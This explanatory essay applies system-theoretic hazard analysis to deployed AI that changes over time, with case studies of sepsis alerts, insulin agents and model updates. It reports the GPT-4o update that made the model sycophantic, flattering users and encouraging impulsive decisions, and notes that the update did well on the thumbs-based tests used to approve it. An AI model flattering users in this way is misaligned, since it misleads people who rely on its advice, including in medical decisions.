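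OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT‑4o update was probably a weaker check than it seemed. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model that learns to please people in the moment will tend to do well in both the training and the test. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the reply at once, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

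The map helps to distinguish two faults here. The first is missing feedback, as OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. The second is in the decision rule. The people who decided on the release knew of the testers' doubts but gave them less weight than the numbers, and another measurement would not necessarily have corrected that.

Users' mental models went out of date too. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so someone who regularly asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on business plans could not know that its approval now meant less.

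All of this comes from OpenAI, which published no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from falsely claiming that it had overruled its testers' doubts.

### Wider use

OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. This use made the faulty update more dangerous, because a flattering reply to someone who wants to stop taking a medicine could contribute to an injury, whereas flattery about a poem does little damage.

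These two uses need different maps even if the model is identical, because the poet controls a poem, while the patient controls her own treatment and may overestimate the model's medical knowledge. The analyst may also have to add losses such as death and injury, which a team analysing a writing assistant could reasonably have left out.

The number of users matters even when their purposes stay the same. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose a fault leads one user in a million to a harmful decision each week. A trial with 1,000 users would most likely run for a year without a case, but ChatGPT would produce about 500 cases a week.

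The sepsis alert could spread in a similar way. Its developers built it for very preterm infants. If a hospital extends it to infants born at term, the regression will still use weights from very preterm infants, and clinicians on the new ward may not know which infants the original tests covered.

### A model that adapts in use

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it had kept the earlier version and knew when the new one was released. A model that learns during use can change without any release.

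A system's outputs can vary without the system adapting. An insulin agent that gives two units at a high glucose reading and one unit at a moderate reading is following a single rule. If a week of low readings leads it to give only one unit at the high reading, the rule has changed. On the map, the agent then has a new control algorithm. It may also have a new process model that predicts a stronger response to insulin in this patient.

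An insulin-dosing agent that keeps learning after deployment learns from glucose readings that its own doses helped to produce. Suppose the glucose monitor reads slightly too high for a week. The agent learns to give larger doses to bring the readings down. A caregiver then replaces the monitor. The readings are now correct, but the agent still uses the rule it learned from the wrong ones, so the patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low even though no part is still faulty.

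Rismani and colleagues use the insulin case to illustrate adaptivity, but none of the seven loss scenarios they list for the artificial pancreas arises from adaptation. Their scenarios cover poor training, a badly designed reward, wrong readings, broken hardware, and mismatches in tuning or sampling. The analysts did not consider operational settings. The case is therefore a good reason to look for hazards from adaptation, but it isn't evidence that the analysis found any.

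More detailed guidance comes from research on self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort adaptations by how they affect safety and by what engineers can establish before use. The examples here apply their four types to an artificial pancreas:

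- Non-interference: the adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions. The device changes how often it backs up its records.
- Static assurance: the device chooses among settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in any conditions it might meet.
- Constrained assurance: the device chooses from a fixed set, but a setting may be safe only in certain conditions. It may raise its dose limit only after checking that recent readings justify this.
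- Dynamic assurance: engineers cannot list the options in advance, or cannot show that they are safe, so the device has to assess each one while running.

An agent that freely learns new dosing rules needs dynamic assurance. For these systems, Diemert and Weber tell analysts to consider whether a fail-safe setting could arrive too late and whether the system's goals could be out of date. For example, a patient who becomes pregnant may need a tighter glucose range than the agent is still targeting. Engineers could limit the agent to dosing rules they have already tested, but would give up some of the personalisation that made reinforcement learning attractive.

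### The same alert, different patients

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial alert that many US hospitals run inside their electronic records. It scores hospital patients in general for their risk of sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said they were getting too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the data supported what the nurses had said. They aligned the records of 24 hospitals in four health systems by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

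| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Wong and colleagues used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They mention no change to the model.

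The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations cannot account for the whole rise. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 patients who never triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from about 14% of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day had to come from sicker patients, COVID-19 itself, or both.

The controlled process on the map had changed because the patients were different. The meaning of the feedback had also changed. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt an unsuitable response to a patient with a viral infection. Nurses could also attend to only so many alerts, however accurate they were. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows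 onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the model had become worse at recognising sepsis (called dataset shift when a new mix of patients causes it) or was correctly flagging more patients who were in danger. Pausing the alerts would do little harm in the first case but might lead to deaths in the second. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies of sepsis alerts in general, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. This is an association across many different systems and does not establish that the Epic model saved anyone.

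Later evaluations make the Epic model look less dependable, though they do not settle what happened in 2020. Researchers often measure such models by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of sepsis than to a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

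Epic has since developed a second version of its sepsis model. Tuttle and colleagues tested it on 31,951 hospitalisations in and around Boston in 2024, while clinicians could not see its scores. They used the common method of giving each hospitalisation one score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

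They then repeated the test hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each high score. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to a clinician's experience because, unlike the common method, it counts the false alerts that a patient triggers days before becoming ill.

The result varies with the hospital as well as the method. Tuttle and colleagues cite one study that found hour-by-hour AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 at four other hospital systems, and another in which a locally trained version reached 0.84. Those studies used somewhat different time windows, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a hospital that assumed its AUC would match another hospital's could be badly wrong.

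### New settings, new tools and late discoveries

Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a sepsis alert for eight hours each time it fired, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They think muting after early false alarms blocks later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital could therefore make the alert much less useful by changing a setting meant to help staff, even if the model stays the same.

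Developers can quickly change a language model's behaviour by changing its settings, without retraining it. Before OpenAI began to withdraw a sycophantic GPT-4o update, it revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany users' messages, to reduce the sycophancy. A careless revision could presumably do harm just as quickly.

New tools usually alter the map more visibly. Suppose a hospital connects the sepsis alert to its ordering system, so that every alarm automatically orders a blood culture. The regression's weights stay the same, but a false alarm now leads to an unnecessary blood draw from a preterm infant as well as distracting a clinician. The analyst has to add a control action from the alert to the laboratory. The clinician can still order cultures too, so the map now has two controllers that may duplicate an order, or both omit it because each relies on the other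 to place it.

A discovery is different because nothing in the deployed system has to change. For example, users of an image generator might find that it can produce convincing prescription forms. The model could already do this at release, but the filters for adult content never checked for it and the analyst's map omitted the hazard. Rismani and colleagues note that emerging capabilities in generative systems can appear as new control actions, which an analyst working from an earlier list would not examine.

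People can also discover that a model does less than they thought. Suppose a hospital chose the second Epic model for its AUC of 0.86 and then read the hour-by-hour results. The software would be the same, but the hospital would have good reason to stop treating the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### Slow drift and sudden mismatch

All five kinds of change can leave a model with safeguards that no longer suit it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats this mismatch as a separate hazard and describes how it can arise slowly or suddenly.

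In the slow version, which the paper calls correlated drift, people relax several safeguards over weeks or months in response to the same pressure. On a neonatal ward, for example, false alarms might lead management to lengthen the muting period, the developers to raise the threshold, and physicians to stop recording why they ignored an alarm. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all reduce the margin for error.

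When several checks weaken at once, the combined effect can be larger than anyone expects. If two independent checks each catch 90% of errors, 1% get past both, but if each catches only 70%, 9% do. The people responsible for either check would see that it had become somewhat less thorough, but not that nine times as many errors were getting past both.

A model swap can create a sudden mismatch, because the safeguards remain calibrated to the old model. This could easily happen with the Epic model. Wong and colleagues counted alerts on the original version at a score of about 6, whereas Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the first evaluation of its successor. Tuttle and colleagues' figures imply that the new version would trigger an alert in about 14% of hospitalisations at a threshold of 25 and in more than a quarter at 6. A hospital that installed the new version but kept the old threshold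 could have far more alarms the next morning, even if the new model was better. These sources give no evidence that any hospital made this mistake.

Both patterns are plausible at AI companies, which are the paper's subject, but the researchers worked from public documents and say they have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice. They also found both patterns with another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in everyday work combine. Drift is hard to find with STPA because each small relaxation may look safe by itself, which is the same problem Baumgart and Punnekkat described for combined messages.

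### Are these scenarios unique to AI?

Slow drift is older than machine learning, as the series of small savings at Bhopal showed. This casts doubt on the claim by Rismani and colleagues that loss scenarios from evolving capabilities are unique to AI. They say that traditional STPA, applied to systems with fixed capabilities, does not typically consider these scenarios.

Leveson's 2004 paper on her theory already covered such scenarios as asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in related parts. One of her examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. It flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but engineers had kept the older rocket's inertial reference software. The software became dangerous because the rocket around it had changed, much as a sepsis alert can become unsuitable when the patients change.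 The changed catalyst at Moerdijk fits the same pattern.

Diemert and Weber also include among STPA's essential ideas the possibility that a component or its environment adapts or evolves. They applied their extended version of STPA to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an unmanned underwater vehicle, none of which they describe as using machine learning. For the vehicle alone, they wrote 60 loss scenarios. In one, a sensor slows down and the vehicle responds by choosing a new configuration. But the vehicle's internal model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it speeds up and records bad measurements. The insulin analysis lacked scenarios of this kind, in which a controller adapts itself into a hazardous state.

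The claim of uniqueness is therefore wrong as it stands. There is more support for the weaker claim that analysts using STPA have often neglected such changes. Diemert and Weber believed they were the first to apply the method to self-adaptive systems, and warned that using the general version without understanding these systems could produce an inadequate analysis. Most of the maps in Qi and colleagues' survey left out development, including the people who could retrain the model. But Diemert and Weber did not test whether their extension finds more than ordinary STPA, and analysts' omissions do not prove that the method itself is inadequate.

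Machine learning may still make the problem worse, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways the developers didn't intend. OpenAI changed a model to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and the new version encouraged impulsive decisions. An engineer who changes a catalyst can identify the new substance and test it with the liquids it will meet. Ordinary software updates also have unintended effects, but programmers can usually inspect the lines they changed, whereas inspecting the weights of a large neural network doesn't explain its behaviour in a comparable way.

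Updates can also be frequent. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Staff at a hospital that had built a patient service on that model would have had a new controller to understand every two or three months, on OpenAI's schedule. By contrast, suppliers rarely change a chemical plant's catalysts at their own discretion and without notice.

The class of scenarios that Rismani and colleagues describe is most useful to an analyst as a question to ask about every box on the map, including those that contain no AI. If a laboratory adopts a faster blood test or a hospital cuts its night staff, the sepsis alert's threshold can become wrong, just as it can when the regression is retrained.

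## Why a changed part calls for a new analysis of the whole

Testing the sepsis regression alone would reveal neither the faster blood test nor the cut in night staff. The case for analysing the system again has four premises:

1. A hazard analysis holds only under its assumptions about how the parts behave and what the controllers believe.
2. Deployment changes parts, uses and beliefs, so some of these assumptions stop being true.
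3. A change in one part can make an unchanged part's action unsafe.
4. A component test of the changed part need not reveal this.

If all four are true, a good test result for the changed part does not show that the system is still safe. Someone has to go back to the map and analyse whatever the change affects.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Analysts who conclude that infants with sepsis will get a timely test have assumed, among other things, that staff look at every alert. If staff stop looking, the conclusion loses its support, though it may still be true. In slides that draw on Leveson's work, the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) goes further and states that accidents occur when assumptions are wrong from the start or become wrong over time. That is a little too simple, because a false assumption can go years without causing harm.

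The retrained models, changed patients and new uses already described give the second premise plenty of support. Deployment can also undermine an assumption without anyone deciding to change anything. Many US states use a score to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues point out that a physician who worries about their patients' combined scores may refuse some patients the treatment they need. They identified this risk by analysing the system and did not measure how often it happens.

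The third premise follows from how the parts connect. Rismani and colleagues note that a hazard in one process can lead to losses in another through shared control actions and feedback.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to detect sepsis in infants and sends all the alerts to one team of nurses, who check the infant's record and call the ward if they are worried. The figures here are invented. The model makes 1,000 assessments a week, and in 2% of them the infant has sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that trigger an alert, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of assessments without sepsis that trigger no alert, is 90%. The model therefore produces 114 alerts a week, of which 16 are true and 98 are false. The nurses can review 150 a week, so they review them all and catch 16 of the 20 cases.

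Then more hospitals with the same mix of infants join the group, and the number of assessments doubles. The model now raises 228 alerts a week. The nurses still review 150, in random order, and never get to the other 78.

In a separate scenario, the group stays at its original size, but the developers update the model. Its sensitivity rises to 90% and its specificity falls to 80%. In every scenario:

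cases caught = true alerts × (alerts reviewed ÷ all alerts)

| | Original | Use doubled | Model updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments per week | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| True alerts | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| False alerts | 98 | 196 | 196 |
| All alerts | 114 | 228 | 214 |
| Alerts reviewed | 114 | 150 | 150 |
| Cases caught | 16 (80%) | about 21 (53%) | about 12.6 (63%) |

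The nurses' routine did not change. Taking alerts in random order was safe while they could get through all of them, but it became unsafe when they could not. This is an example of the third premise, because a change elsewhere made the routine unsafe.

When use doubles, the developers have no changed part to test. If they repeated the old test anyway, they would get 80% and 90% again, because neither figure depends on the number of assessments.

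In testing, the updated model misses half as many cases as before and raises twice as many false alerts. A hospital most concerned about missed cases could reasonably approve it. But whether the update helps depends on how many alerts the nurses can review, which the test does not measure. They have to review more than 190 alerts a week to catch more cases than before, and a team that can review only 150 would catch fewer.

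The result also depends on the random order of review. If the developers had only lowered the threshold on the same score, and the nurses could sort the week's alerts by score, they would review the original 114 alerts first and catch at least the original 16 cases. In practice, alerts arrive one at a time, and a nurse on Monday night can't wait to compare them with Friday's. A retrained model may also rank the infants differently.

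### A more accurate model and a worse team

The invented figures show only that such an effect is possible. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested a related effect on people in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned a worker 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. A worker who didn't trust Marvin could have the right answer computed instead, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its label would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

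Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now go wrong only on small blue squares, and these workers did better than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. For another group, Marvin also began to make mistakes on objects where the workers had learned to trust it. They did worse than workers without an update because they had to relearn where Marvin went wrong.

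The experiment supports the third and fourth premises. The workers' old rule for when to trust Marvin began to hurt their results, even though Marvin's accuracy score had gone up. But the game leaves out most of what matters on a ward. The players had no expertise of their own, and they learned after each round whether they had chosen well, so they could adjust fairly quickly. A clinician may not find out for days that an infant without an alert had sepsis, so she could take much longer to adjust.

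### Would better tests or monitoring be enough?

Someone could object that these component tests were simply poor ones. This is an attack on the fourth premise, and it has some force. Bansal and colleagues propose a better test themselves, the compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the new version is right wherever the old one was, so users can keep trusting it in those cases. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The AUC rose in all six comparisons, but the new classifier got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a drastic change, so ordinary retraining may introduce fewer new errors. The researchers found that developers could usually make an update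 somewhat more compatible, with little loss of performance, by penalising new errors during training.

A developer using this score could have spotted the problem with the second group's Marvin. The score would help the nurses less, because the updated sepsis model could have a compatibility of up to 0.89, higher than in any of those six comparisons, and the nurses would still catch fewer cases. When use doubles, the model stays the same, so its compatibility with the old version is 1, but the share of cases caught falls from 80% to 53%.

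The developers could reveal both problems by simulating the whole review process, including the nurses, but that would no longer be a component test. Someone would first have to realise that the nurses' capacity mattered, and analysts draw the map to find factors like this.

Monitoring the model after release seems more promising because nobody has to foresee the fault, but a hospital can monitor the wrong thing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it uses a model to choose those who are likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment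 from the patients who benefit from it.

The harm can improve the model's score. In an invented example, the hospital used to treat 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 live for six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 50 do with treatment and 30 without it. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but it also raises the model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.65 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

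The AUC can also fall because a model helps patients. If an alert leads staff to treat high-risk patients who would previously have gone untreated, and the treatment works, fewer of the flagged patients become ill. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient feature, and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. That is enough to refute the general claim that a model that still predicts well must be helping patients.

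Monitoring missed cases and deaths would avoid this mistake, but it would reveal the harm only after infants had suffered it. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a system's safety. For example, the nurses' manager could count unreviewed alerts and would notice the problem in the first week. This is probably the best form of monitoring, but it only works if an analysis has already identified the assumptions.

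So a well-chosen test or monitor can replace a new analysis when the team already knows what could go wrong. The fourth premise still holds in other cases.

### Does worst-case design already cover change?

The definition of a hazard includes worst-case surrounding conditions, so a careful analysis might seem to allow for change already. If so, the second premise would be false, because any changed conditions would still fall within what the analysts had assumed.

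This works if the analysts set a limit and the system stays within it. If the hospitals had planned for 2,000 assessments a week and hired enough nurses to review 228 alerts, then when use doubled, someone would only have to check that the limit still held. But the "worst case" in the definition refers to the surroundings, like the wind around a nuclear plant, and a retrained model is inside the system boundary. At worst, a retrained model could raise an alert at every assessment, and no hospital would hire enough nurses to review 2,000 alerts a week in case that happened.

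Designers can also be wrong about what they need to allow for. According to Leveson, Boeing's 787 had two lithium-ion battery incidents in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the assumed rate was one in 10 million. The actual rate was nearly 400 times the assumed one. She also cites accidents in which engineers had decided against specific protection because they had calculated that the event was very unlikely.

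The objection therefore succeeds for changes within limits that the analysts stated and the designers provided for. It fails for changes that nobody considered.

### Can analysts account for unknown capabilities?

A general-purpose model may have capabilities that neither its developers nor its users have discovered. A sceptic could accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a new analysis would leave out the same unknown capabilities as the old one.

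Analysts can avoid part of this problem with STPA because it starts from losses and control actions, so they don't need a full list of what the model can do. If a model can send orders to the laboratory, they can ask what happens when it orders a test for the wrong infant, or orders one too late, without knowing why it might do so. If the hospital then removes the model's access to the ordering system, the model can't make any of these errors, including those that would have come from abilities nobody had imagined.

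This works well for tools and permissions, because people grant them and can count them, but much less well for a model that produces text or pictures for the public, because nobody can list everything people might do with the output.

Such gaps are harder to notice because, as Leveson describes, people who can't think of a plausible way for something to happen tend to assume that it is impossible or very unlikely. An analyst may therefore leave a row of her table empty only because she couldn't think of an entry. Rismani and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing several analysts who differ from one another and comparing their lists. This should reduce oversights, but it can't reveal a capability that none of the analysts knows about. Rismani and colleagues also expect PHASE to offer useful insights into increasingly agentic systems, meaning AI that pursues tasks with little supervision,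 but none of their three cases involved one.

The objection does not show that a new analysis is useless, but it does rule out calling one complete.

### What if models change faster than analysts can work?

Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners at six companies and found that the fast pace of the machine learning industry makes it hard to adopt methods like STPA. If developers release a new version before the analysts have finished studying the last one, each analysis describes a model that is no longer in use.

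This objection is about whether anyone can act on the conclusion. It doesn't weaken any of the four premises, and it even strengthens the second. An outdated map is still inaccurate when nobody has had time to revise it. If the analysts can't keep up, the people in charge have to release fewer updates or accept hazards that nobody has examined.

They can ease this choice by having a range of changes analysed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses such a proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had until then approved only algorithms that stay fixed. A manufacturer would describe the changes it expected to make and a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release changes that followed the protocol without another review.

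For the group of hospitals, such a protocol might allow any update that keeps sensitivity at 80% or more, produces at most 150 alerts a week and introduces few new errors. Developers could retrain the model as often as they liked within these limits. But the analysts would have to examine the whole system first, because nobody could work out the limit of 150 alerts a week from the model alone.

Someone also has to enforce the protocol when a release is late. Leveson and Thomas describe engineering companies where project managers skip checks to stay on schedule and assume the next phase will cover them.

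### Could repeated analysis make decline look normal?

Repeating an analysis could even do harm if analysts take the system's current state as their standard each time. After use doubles, the share of cases the nurses catch falls from 80% to 53%. If the next analysts treat 53% as normal, they will welcome a change that raises it to 58% and won't ask why it fell from 80%.

Feng and colleagues simulated a similar effect in model updates. They call it bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which researchers compare each new drug with the last one approved. In one simulation, a manufacturer keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic model. Each update lowers either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raises the other by 1.25 points. The approval rule allows one measure to fall by up to 5 points if the other improves, so each update looks acceptable compared with the last. But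 the manufacturer alternates which measure it lowers, so every pair of updates reduces both by 1.25 points. By the end, the approved model is significantly worse than the first one on both measures.

The researchers controlled this decline by requiring each update to be acceptable in comparison with every version approved so far. Comparing updates only with the first version did not work well either. In another simulation, where the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, the approved models' performance varied widely under that rule. Comparing each update only with the last version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so the stricter rule can lower average performance.

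These simulations assume that the patients never change, and they measure only the model's accuracy, so they don't test hazard analysis. But analysts can take the same precaution by keeping a record of the original losses and assumptions. In each new analysis, they can compare the system with that record as well as with its state at the last analysis.

Good comparisons are of little use unless someone acts on them. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices, including alarms, did not work or were inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected the problems. Leveson describes defensive avoidance, a tendency to explain away topics that are stressful or conflict with other pressing goals. A manager who has just doubled the use of the alert has a motive to avoid hearing about unreviewed alerts.

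This leaves the four premises unchanged but adds a condition to the conclusion. A new analysis protects people only if the analysts remember the old standard and someone has the authority to enforce it.

### How much to analyse again

The third and fourth premises are claims about what can happen. They do not imply that most changes create hazards, so they can't justify repeating the full analysis after every update.

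The amount of new analysis should depend on which assumptions the change affects. If the hospitals move the sepsis model to a new server and the alerts arrive as before, an analyst can confirm this and stop. If use doubles, the losses and hazards stay the same, and she may only have to examine how the extra alerts affect the nurses. If an update introduces new errors, she also has to examine what clinicians believe about the alert and what they do when there isn't one. If the hospitals let the alert order blood cultures itself, she has to redraw part of the control structure and look for new unsafe control actions. If they start using the model for adults, she may have to reconsider the losses too.

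This advice is circular, because the analyst has to know something about a change's effects before she can decide how closely to examine them. A reasonable compromise is to check every change briefly against the list of assumptions and examine it further only if one of them may no longer hold. This check will still miss a change that affects an assumption nobody wrote down.

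## When and how to repeat the analysis

Checking each change against a list of assumptions works only if someone notices the change. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a real hospital that introduced a new type of surgery. Patients needed a particular medication beforehand. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and those patients had suffered no ill effects. Nobody told her that this operation was different. The physician's handoff to her did not cover the medication, the electronic record did not say who should give it, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. The omission happened three times before an investigation identified these causes.

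The hospital knew that it was adding an operation. Apparently nobody saw that it was also changing the nurse's job.

### Four reasons to look again

Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to update a PHASE analysis as the product changes, especially if the control structure changes, but they do not say how to detect such changes. Leveson's work on warning signs provides most of that guidance. Together, these sources support four triggers for repeating the analysis: a planned change, an incident or near miss, a broken assumption, and a scheduled review.

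A planned change is the easiest to act on because its date is known. Leveson uses the term "signpost" for a future point at which the safety controls may need to change. Designers identify signposts and decide what should happen at each. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could set signposts at a new version of the model, a new group of infants, or a new permission such as ordering tests. But signposts cover only changes that someone foresaw, and probably no one would have foreseen the nurse's new duty.

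Incidents can reveal what the planners missed, and a near miss does so without anyone being harmed. Suppose a mother says that her baby has stopped feeding, and the clinician orders a blood culture although no alarm has sounded. The culture is positive and the baby is treated in time, but the alert missed the case, and the mother who caught it was not on the map.

A short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety because people do not report every incident. Leveson describes organisations that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reports fell, but serious accidents increased because people hid minor incidents, so nobody investigated their causes.

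Broken assumptions can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey the onboard system in a conflict, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to Leveson, the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for a while, and the airline had long failed to train its pilots that way. Either nobody had the job of checking the training, or whoever had it did not do it. A check of the night rota or the training records would have revealed the problem before the collision.

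A scheduled review is meant to catch changes that nobody planned, reported or measured. Leveson recommends revisiting the list of warning signs periodically but does not give an interval. A sensible interval depends on how quickly the system changes. An annual review might suit a ward where the model and staffing rarely change, but it would have missed most of the five major updates that GPT-4o received in about a year.

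### Leading indicators for the sepsis alert

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed mainly to help the US Army plan under uncertainty. Many industries instead look for general signs of danger, such as a maintenance backlog. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped predict the accident. Leveson therefore starts from the assumptions of one particular system.

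She divides these assumptions into three types. Designers assume that their models of the world are correct, that people will build and operate the system as intended, and that later changes will not undermine either. For each indicator, the analyst records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The table gives one example of an indicator for each type.

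| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds before clinicians suspect sepsis | Compare the time of each alarm with the time of the first order for a blood culture | Monthly | The data team looks for features in the training set that reflect clinicians' suspicion |
| A clinician examines the infant after every alarm | Count alarms with no recorded examination within 30 minutes | Weekly | The ward manager reviews staffing, and the development team reviews false alarms |
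| The infants resemble those in the developers' tests | Compare gestational age and the share of infants with an alarm against the test records | Monthly, and before the ward admits a new group | The hospital suspends any policy that relies on the alert, and the developers retest it |

The assumption about the alarm's timing could have been false from the start if the model learned to detect the physicians' suspicion. A hospital could find this out in the first month of use. The comparison of infants would show a change like the one in the 24 US hospitals at the start of the pandemic.

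An indicator also needs a limit at which someone acts, and a limit set too low causes needless investigations. Suppose the ward has 20 alarms a week and each normally has a 5% chance of going unexamined. If the manager investigates whenever at least two go unexamined in a week, chance alone will cause about 14 investigations a year. If she waits for four, chance will cause fewer than one a year. If the share of unexamined alarms rose to 20%, she would still have a 59% chance of noticing within a week with the higher limit, and an 83% chance within two. These figures treat the alarms as independent, but on a busy night several may go unexamined together.

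Leveson decides which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. By this test, an engineer can ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft, but a hospital has to consider that staff may stop examining infants after an alarm. The analyst therefore doesn't have to invent a probability for human behaviour. The drawback is that a great many assumptions could plausibly fail.

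Leveson proposes handling most assumptions through design. Shaping actions help to keep an assumption true. For example, the alert could stay on the screen until a clinician records an examination. Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail. The hospital could, for instance, plan to call in another nurse when alarms go unexamined. It then has to check only that these measures work. When Leveson and others analysed a new safety authority for the shuttle programme, they listed 250 risks, but most did not need continual assessment.

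A little evidence suggests that the approach finds new warning signs. Researchers applied EWaSAP, an extension of STPA, to a drinking water plant and identified 43 signs. The plant was already using six of them, and its managers and staff thought 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The study shows that people at the plant found some of the signs useful, but it doesn't show that the signs prevented accidents. Leveson recalls that documenting the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system took a reasonable amount of effort, but she calls this experience anecdotal.

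Collecting the signs helps only if someone responds to them. Leveson recommends agreeing on the response before an assumption fails, because people under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news. She also suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring. On the ward, for example, the manager who promised that the alert would save money should probably not be the only person counting the unexamined alarms.

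### A procedure for one change

Neither PHASE nor Leveson's paper on indicators gives step-by-step instructions for re-analysing a single change, so the following procedure is a synthesis. The four questions, loss scenarios and requirements come from STPA, and the record of assumptions comes from Leveson. The order of the steps, the rule for when to stop and any step marked "synthesis" go beyond these sources.

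1. Log the change. Record what will change, who decided it, when it takes effect, and which written assumptions it might break.
2. Mark every control loop that contains the changed part. Then mark every controller whose process model refers to that part, even if the controller never uses it (synthesis).
3. Take each control action in the marked loops and each control action of a marked controller. Ask again when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it or prolong it.
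4. Add any control actions and feedback that the change creates, and remove any that it ends. Ask the same four questions about the new actions.
5. Revise the loss scenarios and safety requirements. Every new requirement relies on assumptions, so add those to the list.
6. Check that the losses and the system boundary still fit. If they do not, return to the first step of STPA (synthesis).

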